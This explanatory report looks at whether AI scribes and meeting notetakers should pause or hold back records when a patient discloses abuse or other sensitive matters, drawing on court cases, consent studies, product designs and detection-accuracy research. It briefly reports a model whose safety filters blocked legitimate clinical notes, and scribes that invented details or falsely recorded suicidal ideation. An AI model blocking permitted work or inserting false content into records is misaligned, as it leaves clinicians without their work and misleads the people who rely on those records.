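A federal court in California has ruled that *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* can continue, but has not decided the claims themselves. The plaintiffs say that the notetaker company Otter recorded conversations without everyone's consent and used them to train its models. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi K. Lee found they had plausibly alleged an injury. She let the main wiretapping and privacy claims go forward. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

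Otter had argued that it only provided a service to the meeting's host. Clifford Chance writes that the court held Otter to be a third-party eavesdropper, which makes the decision sound more final than it was, since nobody has yet found Otter liable. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) states more precisely that the allegations, if true, were enough for the plaintiffs to pursue the eavesdropping argument.

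Clifford Chance reports that plaintiffs who claim a communication was confidential must give factual detail about its substance, and that calling it "private" or "sensitive" is not enough. Someone who sues over the recording of a sensitive disclosure may therefore have to describe in a court filing roughly what she wanted to keep private.

A federal court in Illinois reached a different result in January 2026. A dental patient alleged that Heartland Dental and its telephone supplier, RingCentral, had used AI to record and analyse patients' calls without telling her. As Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* explains, the court held that RingCentral's software fell within an exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. Heartland was not liable simply for buying the service. The decision concerned the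 federal Wiretap Act, so the same conduct could still be unlawful under the stricter state laws.

Another ruling might create legal risk for a tool designed to recognise disclosures. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a case in which a third party, the call-analysis company Invoca, allegedly spotted phrases, analysed conversations with AI and detected sentiment without disclosure. The court found the allegations sufficient to plead eavesdropping under California law, partly because Invoca was able to use the data for its own purposes. A scribe that listens for signs of violence also spots phrases and may well analyse sentiment. If the vendor can use the results for its own purposes and nobody has told the patient, she could have grounds for a privacy claim, even though the feature was meant to protect her privacy.

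Patients may also have little power to check what a scribe left out. The AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington State judge treated exam-room audio as serving administrative purposes, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and found that patients have no right to it. If other courts agree, a woman whose disclosure is missing from the note might not be able to get the recording to prove she made it.

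Chatbot users have even weaker protection in at least one respect. In *United States v. Heppner*, summarised by Mayer Brown, a federal court in New York declined in February 2026 to extend attorney-client privilege to material a defendant had prepared with the chatbot Claude. The court noted that Anthropic's policy reserved a right to disclose user data, so he could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. The ruling concerned a criminal defendant's claim of privilege and does not mean that anyone can obtain another person's chats, but it makes what a chatbot stores a more serious matter than many users probably suppose.

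These decisions depend on who agreed to a recording, what the vendor may do with it and who can claim confidentiality. They neither require nor forbid an assistant to stop when a conversation becomes sensitive.

### Recording by default is also a choice

A tool that waits to be asked before it stops is already recording, because somebody decided that it should. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a man in San Diego who says he learned that an AI scribe had recorded his appointment only when he later read his notes, too late to ask it to stop. Similar suits are pending against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, and against a children's hospital in Ohio, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations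 to train AI model*. These are allegations, but they show that a right to object is of little use to patients who don't know what is being done with their conversations.

A health service that records every visit has already made a choice about the patient's words, which is a good reply to the claim that waiting leaves the decision with her. The service made that choice mainly to save doctors' time, not for her own good, so it does not count as paternalism in Dworkin's sense, but the patient still did not make it.

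Defenders of waiting can answer that the patient agreed to the recording when the visit began. The strength of this answer depends on what patients understand when they agree and whether they would still agree later in the conversation.

Lawrence and colleagues tested the first point by showing patients a brief description of an AI scribe and a fuller one. Of 103 patients, 84 consented after reading the brief version, and 57 consented after reading the fuller one, which covered the AI's features, data storage and corporate involvement. So about a quarter of the sample agreed to something they would have refused had they known more. Of the 103 patients, 101 said it was important to know who had access to the recordings, which is what the patient in the clinic example needs to know.

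The patients were mostly university graduates who had already encountered an AI scribe and were willing to answer an hour-long survey about it, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the direction of the result is believable, and it casts doubt on the very low refusal rates that health systems report. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. A low refusal rate after posting a sign may mean that patients are content, or that they have not read it.

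Giving patients more information would help, but clinicians in the study said they had little time to do it. One said that asking for consent and giving an explanation was "a waste of time" when every second of a visit counts. Even a patient who understood everything at the start would have agreed only to a recording of the visit she expected.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit, asking again in the room, and giving them a clear way to withdraw. A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) also wants patients to be able to withdraw consent and to give it separately from other paperwork, and says, "Once every 10 years is not enough." These measures would make the initial agreement more genuine, but they still rely on a distressed person to notice that the conversation has changed and to say so.

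A British experiment gives some idea of how people judge a recording that continues through distress. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and colleagues surveyed carers in England and analysed 1,102 responses. Everyone read about a social worker's home visit to assess Alex, who has mobility problems, for care. During the conversation Alex becomes tearful, and the social worker waits before going on. In one version, the social worker types notes throughout. In another, AI records the whole conversation and the social worker checks its summary. In the third, AI also records and summarises the conversation, but nobody checks the summary.

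Respondents then rated the process on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral:

| Did the process... | Human notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| respect Alex's privacy? | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| give Alex enough control over the assessment and what it recorded? | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| provide enough information for a fair decision? | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |

Having a person check the AI summary greatly improved control and the quality of the information. On both, the checked summary did about as well as human notes, with no statistically significant difference, but it still did worse on privacy. This makes sense, since the social worker can correct a summary but cannot undo the fact that a machine recorded Alex crying. Professional review therefore addresses concerns about a bad record much better than concerns about having been recorded.

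Even human notes scored only 3.36 for control, so respondents did not think Alex had much say under the old system either. The experiment is a limited guide to what people in distress want, because the respondents were judging a stranger's assessment and did not represent the general public. None of the versions mentioned consent or allowed Alex to stop the recording.

In their written comments, many insisted that the person being assessed must have the chance to consent, though some doubted whether vulnerable people could give it. Others wanted that person to see the summary and correct it. In the clinic example, this would do more than consent at the start of the visit, because each of the two women would see that the summary had gone against her wishes by omitting or including the violence. But she would need to read it away from her partner, so the doctor would do better to show her the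 draft before she leaves the room than to send it to her phone.

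## Asking in the moment, agreeing in advance, or keeping the tool out

An assistant that detects a sensitive moment can ask a person what to do, and companies already sell meeting tools that work this way. People can also decide before the conversation starts, either by setting preferences for the assistant to follow or by keeping it out of certain conversations.

### Asking the presenter or the host

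Since August 2025, Microsoft Teams has been able to warn people who show something private on a shared screen. It checks the screen and not what people say, so it would never react to "my partner hits me", but it is a clear example of a tool that asks and leaves the action to a person:

1. The organiser turns detection on before the meeting. Turning it on later has no effect until everyone leaves and rejoins.
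2. While somebody shares their screen, Teams scans it for about a dozen kinds of number, such as credit card, bank account, passport and social security numbers. Microsoft warns that it does not work on text in other languages than English or on fast-moving content.
3. If Teams finds a likely match, it alerts the presenter and the organiser, but not the other people in the meeting.
4. The presenter can click a button to stop sharing, or dismiss the alert and carry on.

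Microsoft's announcement, *Sensitive Content Detection in Microsoft Teams Now Available*, explains that Teams does not stop screen sharing automatically because the alert may be a false alarm, or the presenter may mean to show the information. It gives the example of a made-up passport number in a sample document, which the presenter would know is fake but the software cannot identify as such. This is the best argument for asking, since a false alarm then leads the presenter to glance at a notification instead of interrupting the presentation.

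The alert appears only after the number is on the screen, so it shortens the exposure but doesn't prevent it. Detection also reduces privacy in other ways, because Teams has to read the screen. Microsoft's *Manage whether meetings in your organization can detect sensitive content* says that Teams stores no images, but meetings with detection on cannot use end-to-end encryption.

Momentum's *Smart Quarantine* asks later and holds back more. Momentum makes software that summarises business meetings and copies the results into a company's customer database. An AI model checks each transcript for eight kinds of content, including personnel matters, harassment complaints, family conversations recorded by mistake, and people's health. The model is meant to consider context, so a sales rep mentioning a competitor's recent acquisition should not trigger it, but an executive discussing a secret acquisition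 should. It flags a meeting only when its confidence is high.

Momentum then stops processing the meeting. It writes no summary, adds nothing to the company's library of calls and sends nothing to the customer database. The host gets a private message with the meeting's title, a brief reason for the flag and three choices: release everything as usual, restrict it to the host and attendees, or delete the meeting permanently.

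If a Teams presenter ignores the alert, the screen stays visible, whereas a Momentum meeting stays on hold indefinitely if the host ignores the message. Momentum's default would be better at keeping an abused patient's note from her partner. But if the doctor forgot to respond, the next doctor would have no note of anything from the visit, including the headaches.

### Asking the wrong person

Both products leave the choice to whoever is presenting or hosting, who may not be the person at risk. If a sales manager shows a spreadsheet of customers' card numbers, the manager gets the alert and the customers never hear about it.

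The problem is worse with harassment. Suppose an employee tells her manager, in a routine meeting he is hosting, that a colleague has been harassing her. Momentum would message the manager. If the colleague is his friend, he can delete the meeting, including her account of the harassment. Restricting the recording to attendees would not help her if the harasser had been there too.

A tool could let the person who made the disclosure choose. In the focus groups reported in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, one participant said of an AI scribe's note, "I would like to review it before it gets uploaded". But most assistants have one user, who gets the controls. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how such assistants affect other people, information-sharing rules that those people could inspect and negotiate are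 still a future direction. Asking the patient is also risky if her partner is beside her when the question appears.

Frequent questions are a burden too. Ursin and Salloch warn that too many alerts and compulsory confirmations cause "alert fatigue", in which clinicians start dismissing them unread. They suggest checking a selection of notes afterwards instead. The engineering staff surveyed for *AutoMeet* also seemed to prefer less work. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important), 38 of them gave automatic removal of personal data an average of 1.87 and compulsory approval of the minutes 2.58. They rated an easy way to start and stop recording most important, at 1.76. They were considering ordinary work meetings, where a mistake usually matters less than in a clinic.

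### Agreeing in advance

A patient can probably think more clearly about her privacy in advance than while she is telling a doctor about violence. She can set a standing preference, an instruction given once that covers later conversations. The assistant then holds back without being asked at the time, but does so on her authority. This largely answers the charge of paternalism, and nobody has to interrupt her to ask.

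Preferences can be broad or detailed. Lawrence and colleagues suggest a "partial opt in", under which a patient might accept an AI scribe at routine visits but not at mental health assessments. Institutions can also set defaults for everyone. Ursin and Salloch propose that scribes in psychiatry and sexual health should record less and require stronger consent, but concede that hospital-wide software may be hard to configure for individual visits.

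*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) argues that general privacy settings are too blunt for assistants that watch a shared screen. A user may want the assistant to use a customer's email address to find the right support ticket but leave the address out of its reply. The design therefore gives each category of content separate permissions for what the assistant may observe, retain and say.

The same division would work well in the clinic example. The patient could let the scribe hear about the violence and keep it in her medical record, but never show it in her online account. Staff at practices around Bath already do roughly this by hand.

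However, a preference about a category of content is useless unless something recognises the category when it comes up. The designers of the *PerceptFence* prototype label each test scenario for it, so it does not have to recognise the category itself. They also tested it only on synthetic material. It removed 97% of the secrets and personal data on types of screen they had kept back for the final test, but it also lost about a quarter of the text the assistant needed for its task.

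The main weakness of standing preferences is that people have to foresee what they will want. Few patients would think to fill in a form about domestic violence before they had decided to tell anyone. A preference can also go out of date, as when a woman gives her partner proxy access years before he first hits her. Her partner might also be sitting beside her when she fills in the form.

Patients seem wary of deciding once for all future visits. Of the 54 people who answered Kathiramalai and colleagues' questions at the fracture clinic, only six wanted to give consent that way. Twelve did not want the AI at all, a standing preference that any practice could follow without having to detect sensitive moments.

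Researchers have met the same problem with camera glasses, since nobody wants to be asked for consent every time a stranger looks at them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proposals that would reuse people's earlier choices but respond to changes in context and let people withdraw consent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes systems that give the choice to the person on camera, who can wear a visible marker or make a gesture to stop a nearby device from recording.

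### Capturing less from the start

CONCORD, the assistant that records only its owner, compares incoming speech with the owner's voice and discards whatever doesn't match. According to *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, CONCORD's designers set the test strictly enough to let through only about 1% of other people's speech, so it also discards about 12% of the owner's.

CONCORD then has to fill the gaps in what it heard by asking the other person's assistant. How much that assistant reveals depends on how close the two people seem to be, which it infers from how they talk. Titles such as "Dr." suggest a professional relationship, while "babe" and vague references to shared rooms suggest an intimate one. The assistant shares very little with professional contacts but gives intimate contacts even highly sensitive details without further checks.

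This rule gives the wrong result for an abused patient, because the person she most needs to keep the secret from is an intimate contact. Suppose she tells her partner only that she has "a thing" on Tuesday, and he offers to drive her. His assistant might ask hers for the address, and hers could give him the address of a domestic violence service. CONCORD correctly withheld information in 97% of the synthetic test cases that called for it, but applying the rule more accurately would not protect her. The design leaves room for users to set their own permissions, so she could block him if she realised she needed to.

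Recording only one side of a conversation also conceals less than people may expect. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise conversations from one speaker's words alone. Summaries based on both sides were better, but the researchers still judged the one-sided summaries high quality. They warn that speakers may wrongly assume their conversations are private.

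A scribe that recorded only the doctor would still pick up questions like "How often does he hit you?" The record could still get the patient hurt by revealing the abuse, but it would lack her exact words, which might help her in court.

Another approach is to capture everything but lock it by default. The smart-glasses survey describes SITARA, a system that blurs every face and keeps an encrypted original, which a trusted service can restore with consent. A medical equivalent would keep all new notes out of patients' online accounts until they asked for them. Software would not have to recognise which notes were sensitive, but patients who didn't need this protection would also lose easy access to their notes. General practices in England currently have to make new notes available online without waiting for patients to ask.

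Any promise to keep less also has to hold everywhere the assistant stores information. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory aid, intended partly for people with memory loss, that stores speech only with consent and lets users delete it. Early versions kept each memory in three databases, and if a deletion failed in one, the assistant could still retrieve the "deleted" memory. The developers moved everything into a single database to prevent this. A chatbot that agreed to forget a disclosure but kept it in a search index would have the same fault.

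### Keeping the tool out

A tool that is kept out of a conversation creates no record to redact, leak or hand over to a court. *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide from the American charity the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), points out that deleting a record does not always erase it. A federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted.

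Harvard's *AI Assistant Guidelines* allow AI assistants in the university's meetings only if they are approved tools with contractual protections. Staff should ask participants to turn off even approved tools if the meeting involves matters such as patient information, identifiable student information, employee performance or privileged legal advice. This also applies to meetings somebody else hosts. If any participant objects to an assistant, it normally stays off, though people who use one because of a disability can seek separate arrangements.

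Safety Net, the charity's technology project, went further after Zoom changed its privacy policy. Its *Leave the Meeting* told victim advocates to refuse to take part in any meeting with Zoom's AI summaries switched on if confidential matters might come up. Safety Net worried that Zoom employees might review the content to improve the product. The charity's later guide makes an exception for a survivor who is "fully informed, consenting, and in control", but says it is safest to exclude AI from any confidential or therapeutic conversation.

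This is sensible advice for a domestic violence service, where staff can assume that almost any conversation with a survivor will be sensitive. But Safety Net also advised against using Teams with live captions for confidential conversations, which could exclude deaf people who rely on captions to take part.

A rule based on the type of meeting works much less well in general practice, because patients disclose violence at appointments booked for something else. The Family Practice Western College's *AI Scribe use in General Practice* tells patients that a scribe may be inappropriate for sensitive subjects. Patients who are unsure whether such a subject will come up can ask their clinician beforehand, but the clinician is even less able than the patient to predict whether it will.

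Institutions therefore add a fallback for conversations that change direction. Harvard suggests that participants propose to "discontinue the use of AI assistants for the time being". A professor in a budget meeting can do this more easily than a patient in tears. The California health system that bars AI scribes from certain kinds of care relies on the clinician to stop the recording.

There is little evidence on how well that fallback works. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* covers an 11-week trial there with 15 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The health system reported no breaches of its rules, but clinicians did not use the scribe in a third of the 8,100 visits, and nobody recorded why. The figures cannot show how often a forbidden subject came up, or whether the clinician remembered to stop recording.

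A practice could close the gap by banning scribes from every appointment, but it would lose a lot of time. Clinicians in the trial spent an average of 6 minutes writing each note, compared with 14 for colleagues outside it. The colleagues worked in different specialties, so the scribe may not account for the whole difference.

### The options in the clinic example

The table shows how the options would differ in treating the patient's disclosure, assuming that she booked the appointment about headaches and that the scribe recognises what she says.

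| Option | Who is interrupted | Who learns what | What remains on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe alerts the doctor during the visit | The doctor, and probably the patient | Anyone who sees the alert learns that something sensitive came up | The recording up to that point, and whatever the doctor keeps after it |
| The scribe holds the note until the doctor decides | The doctor, after the visit | Her partner learns nothing unless the doctor releases the note to her account | The recording, transcript and held note, unless the doctor deletes them |
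| The scribe follows her earlier request to keep her home life out of her online account | Nobody | Later doctors can read about the violence, but her partner can't | The full note, with online access blocked |
| The scribe records only the doctor's voice | Nobody | Her partner can probably work it out from the note | The gist of the disclosure, without her own words |
| The practice bars scribes from sensitive appointments | Nobody, since she booked about headaches | Her partner can read about the violence, as he could without the rule | The full recording and note |

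An earlier request works best, but most patients in her position won't have made one. For everyone else, holding the note is probably the best option, because it doesn't interrupt the disclosure or destroy anything. But the doctor then decides after the patient has gone home. The doctor could phone to ask what she wants, but her partner might answer.

The scribe could instead alert the doctor privately as the visit ends. If the patient is alone, the doctor can ask her what should happen to the note. Her answer could become the default for later visits, and she could change it at any time. But if the scribe misses the disclosure, the note goes to her online account as usual without anyone asking her.

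## How well a sensitive moment can be recognised

Language models are good at recognising plain written statements of abuse or suicidal intent. They do worse when people hint, hesitate or speak in a way that software transcribes badly. Because sensitive moments are rare, even a very accurate tool would raise many false alarms.

### From sound to decision

An AI scribe that holds back unasked has to turn speech into text, work out who said what, classify the text as sensitive or ordinary, compare its estimate with a threshold, and act. A mistake at any step can end in a miss or a false alarm:

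| Step | How a miss happens | How a false alarm happens |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "He hits me" becomes "he gets me" | "It hits me at night", about a pain, becomes "he hits me at night" |
| Attribution | The patient's "yes" goes down as the doctor's, so the question looks unanswered | The doctor's "does he hit you?" goes down as the patient's statement |
| Classification | "I have to be careful what I say at home" passes as small talk | "My boss will kill me" counts as a threat |
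| Threshold | The tool puts a real disclosure at 30% but acts only above 50% | The tool puts the judo bruise at 10% and acts above 5% |
| Action | The scribe pauses but leaves the disclosure in the draft | The scribe stays paused while the doctor explains a new prescription |

Researchers have measured the first step, transcribing speech, most thoroughly. The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts the words that software drops, swaps or adds as a share of the words spoken. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 open models on role-played service calls in 14 English accents. The average error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 7.1% for general American speakers, but 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. Even the most accurate model made more than twice as many errors with Scottish speakers as with Australians.

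If errors fell on words at random, all four words of "my partner hits me" would come through correctly about 77% of the time for an Australian and 53% for a Singaporean. These figures are only a rough guide, since errors tend to cluster and a language model can often work out what a garbled sentence meant. But recognition might be worse in a sensitive moment, because most of the speakers were in quiet rooms at home and had nothing to be afraid of.

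An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter. Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* that word error rate gives every word equal weight, although few words in a conversation are sensitive. A transcript can be 95% correct and still get a sensitive word such as "hits" wrong.

People who are disclosing something painful may also speak in the ways that speech recognition software handles worst. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words, such as "um". People speaking a second language use such fillers more than twice as often as native speakers. Losing an "um" does no harm, but according to earlier work cited in *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), error rates are especially high for sounds such as "mmm", which can be answers. If a doctor asks "Has he ever hurt you?",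 a patient may disclose abuse with only a murmur, which the software could miss.

Speech recognisers make more errors overall for some groups. *TRIDENT* (2025), on a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a test of five commercial recognisers that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. It also cites error rates on Jamaican Patois of 89% for Whisper and 30% for a smaller version that researchers trained on Patois recordings. The commercial systems are now old, but Kuhn cites recent work that found poorer transcription for Black patients than for White patients in home-health visits. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) also reports higher error rates for older people and people with dementia or Parkinson's disease. Many of them depend on a carer, who may well have proxy access to their records.

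None of this work counted missed disclosures, so nobody knows how many would result from a given error rate. But a tool can't recognise a sentence that is missing from the transcript, and transcripts will omit more sentences from some patients than from others.

The second step, attribution, can go wrong even when every word is transcribed correctly. Kuhn warns that a scribe may record a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. This matters a great deal for domestic violence, because asking about it is good practice. A scribe that confuses speakers could raise a false alarm for every patient whose doctor asks.

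### Card numbers and disclosures

A payment card number has a fixed form. It usually has 16 digits, and the last is a check digit, chosen so that a simple sum over all the digits comes to a multiple of ten. Only one in ten random strings of digits passes this test, and changing any single digit of a real number makes it fail. A short program can therefore find card numbers in text without understanding the conversation. (In speech the check can backfire, since one misheard digit makes a real number look like a random one.)

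A disclosure has no fixed form. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,312 stretches of conversation from public Chinese chat groups about suicide and labelled one member's level of risk in each. In 37.6% of the high-risk conversations, the only signals were indirect, such as slang, euphemisms and words chosen for their sound. A search for alarming words would have missed one person who wrote of "salt", meaning drugs, and of wanting to "leave", meaning to die. It would also have flagged someone who used the words "die" and "suicide" after losing a game, whom the experts rated as low risk.

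The evidence also tends to come late in a conversation. Wang and colleagues found that models could recognise harmless conversations from the first 30% of the text, but recognised most conversations about suicide attempts only after seeing nearly all of it. In the clinic example, "he gets annoyed when I'm late" might mean little until the patient mentions, ten minutes later, that he keeps her car keys.

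This favours ways of holding back that can wait until the conversation is over. A tool that pauses has to do so quickly, when it has the least information. A tool that holds a note for review can classify the whole conversation after the patient has left, and a chatbot can classify the whole conversation before it selects what to save to memory.

Most tests use English, but a patient may switch to her first language for the hardest part of her story. Translating her words first seems to work reasonably well for Arabic.

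### What the tests found

Models score best on the easiest material. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 180 short case histories about suicidality or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. The researchers wrote the histories from the accounts of people who had lived through these problems. Both models identified the right kind of risk every time.

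But these histories read like referral letters. One states outright that a woman's partner pushes her, throws objects and takes her earnings. Every history also contained a risk, so the test could not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm. Vowels and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence of performance in real clinics, where disclosures are fragmented. They also cite an earlier study in which a chatbot called Amanda identified risk in only a minority of the cases a human coder had identified.

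Real calls to a suicide helpline are a harder test. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, 2026) trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline and tested them on 60 further calls, 18 of them high-risk. The best model for English translations correctly flagged 16 of the 18 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 42. The best model for the original Arabic correctly flagged 12 and wrongly flagged 3. With so few calls, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Training clearly helped, since the same Arabic model had flagged none of the 18 high-risk calls before it was trained.

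Even this test may overstate the software's ability. Helpline operators ask a set of direct questions about suicide, so the subject comes up in plain words on almost every call, whereas a doctor seeing a patient about headaches may never ask about it.

Sensitive moments seem even harder to recognise in ordinary medical conversation. *Using voice recognition and machine learning techniques for detecting patient‐reported outcomes* describes a model that looked for symptoms in automatically transcribed conversations with palliative care patients. It detected 75% of the cases of depression, but only 32% of its flags for depression were right. For anxiety, it detected 39% of cases, and 59% of its flags were right. Depression differs from a disclosure of abuse, but people often talk about both indirectly.

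Models also differ in what they classify as abuse. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on whether each of 475 posts from a relationship advice forum described partner violence. Grok 3 flagged between 16% and 20% of the posts, depending on the genders of the couple, and Llama 4 flagged between 31% and 40%, so the choice of model could roughly double the number of flags. Nobody had established which posts described violence, so these figures do not show which model was more accurate.

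The researchers then changed only the genders in each post. Llama 4 found violence in 40% of the posts when both partners were women, but in 31% when a man described a woman's behaviour. Across all four models, a "yes" was less likely when the perpetrator was a woman. A man whose wife hits him might therefore get less protection from a scribe than a woman who says the same thing, and he may already find it harder to be believed.

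A tool may even fail because the text it reads concerns violence or self-harm. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, researchers used a language model to find patients who had recently lived in a care home. The model could not process 3 of 1,020 notes because they set off its safety filters for violence or self-harm. Those few notes are the ones that a scribe looking for abuse would most need to read.

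Newer models don't always score better on these tests, though they are far more capable than GPT-4 and probably make fewer outright mistakes about what somebody meant. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of more than 40 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 65.0% without examples to follow, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. The score, called F1, combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. No model scored above about 77% from instructions and examples alone, but Gemma-2-9B, a small model, reached 88% after training on the researchers' labels.

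This suggests that much of the difficulty is in drawing lines between categories such as despair and suicidal thoughts, and that a more intelligent model will not necessarily draw them where the labellers did. Models that draw them differently can still have similar overall scores. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both classified about 75% of conversations correctly, but R1 recognised 82% of those about suicide attempts and V3 only 45%.

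### What social workers found in their records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has studied how transcription tools handle sensitive conversations in daily work. It carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, between spring and autumn 2025 according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Most of the interviewees were social workers who used the tools, and the others included managers and technical experts. The tools made errors that would mislead any software designed to detect sensitive moments, though they were not designed to do this themselves.

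Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker told researchers a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had not mentioned it at all. If an AI scribe searched its own draft for signs of risk, an error like this would cause a false alarm.

Accounts of this finding differ. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the British Christian charity CARE, says that false warnings of suicidal ideation have appeared in official records. In the transcript of a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, describes a single instance and says that the social worker removed it before it reached the authority's system.

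Bruff also describes the opposite error. Some records mentioned the weather or somebody's pets but left out what the social worker needed, which was that the parents' intense arguments were distressing the child. A tool that looked for risk only in such a summary would miss the arguments. A detector should therefore work from the transcript, or preferably the audio, though that means keeping the most revealing material for longer.

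Interviews can show that these errors happen but not how often. Hospital staff reported similar errors in an Australian trial described by Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. Of the 43 staff who answered a survey, 47% had seen a scribe invent content, including details of patients' living arrangements. A fifth of those staff said it happened frequently. When a senior clinician compared 18 pairs of notes, the scribe's notes scored slightly higher overall than the clinicians' own, so invented details can turn up in notes that are otherwise good.

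Social workers are supposed to catch these errors, but some check much more carefully than others. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours. According to Bruff, no one admitted to letting errors through, but several had noticed them in colleagues' records. A tool that relies on professionals to dismiss its false alarms will be subject to the same uneven checking.

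### The tool has to listen

An AI scribe can't pause for a sensitive disclosure until it has captured the first words. It also has to keep listening during the pause to know when the conversation has returned to a routine subject such as blood pressure, so the patient might reasonably say that it hasn't paused at all.

There are three partial remedies, and each costs something.

The first is a short buffer. The device keeps, say, the last minute of sound in temporary memory and passes nothing on until the software has checked it. If the patient says that her partner hits her, the device can discard that minute, including the sentence itself. But the transcript always runs a minute behind, and a false alarm destroys a minute of ordinary conversation. A buffer also works badly for a disclosure that emerges over ten minutes, because most of it will have left the buffer before the software recognises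 it. A ten-minute buffer would solve that, but it would hold most of the consultation.

The second is to process everything on the device, or at least on the premises, so that fewer people can hear the recording. The Lebanese helpline used software on site to transcribe calls and remove names, and sent the researchers only the text, because a voice can identify a caller even after names are removed. This usually means using a smaller, less accurate model. The helpline study's best classifiers had about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), too many for a phone or an ordinary surgery computer to run. Rajasekhar and colleagues note that masking particular words in audio is also demanding for small devices, since the software must find exactly where each word starts and ends. Local processing also doesn't stop the note from going to the patient's online account.

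The third option is to switch the microphone off and let only a person switch it back on. This is the only option that stops the listening, and patients can easily understand it. But a doctor who forgets to restart the scribe loses the record of the rest of the visit, and some of the Dutch GPs forgot to start theirs at all. A reminder after five minutes would help, though it might interrupt the patient mid-sentence.

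*Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) describes a project in three care homes that treated all speech as sensitive, so it didn't need to recognise which speech was. The project used microphones to assess how residents with dementia walked. Residents and carers worried about their conversations, so the system stopped capturing audio whenever software detected speech. Detecting speech is much easier than recognising a disclosure, but it still caused false alarms, and a background radio could keep the system switched off for long periods.

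Nicolaou and Efstratiou have since built a filter that removes speech and keeps other sounds. Whisper recovered 5.2% of the spoken words after filtering, compared with 89.0% before. During a pause, a scribe could use such a filter to listen for the door closing at the end of the visit. But without the words, the scribe could not tell that the conversation had moved on to blood pressure.

### Rare moments and false alarms

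Suppose a tool catches 95% of sensitive conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary ones. That would be better than any result above from real conversations. How far anyone can trust its flags still depends on the base rate, which is how common sensitive moments are among all the conversations it hears. For 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| Base rate | Sensitive conversations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
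|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |

The tool has the same error rates in every row. In the middle row, 1,000 of the conversations are sensitive and the tool catches 950. It also flags 1% of the 99,000 ordinary ones, which is 990. So it raises 1,940 flags, and 950 of them (49%) are right. If sensitive moments are ten times rarer, it raises 1,094 flags and only 95 (9%) are right.

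The care-home study shows the same effect with real hospital notes. At one hospital system, the model flagged 96% of the patients who had lived in a care home and 7% of those who had not. Only 4.5% of all the patients had lived in a care home, so just 40% of the flags were correct.

High-risk cases are far more common in Wang and colleagues' chat groups and on the Lebanese helpline than in a GP's surgery, so the results from both look better than they would there. On the helpline's test calls, 16 of the English model's 22 flags (73%) were right. If the model worked equally well where 1% of conversations were high-risk, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

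The base rate of sensitive moments in general practice is probably low. In the IRIS trial, trained practices each recorded about 27 disclosures of domestic violence in a year. If a practice held 25,000 consultations a year, that would be roughly one disclosure per thousand consultations, the rate in the bottom row of the table. Counting other kinds of sensitive moment, and disclosures that doctors did not record, would raise the figure.

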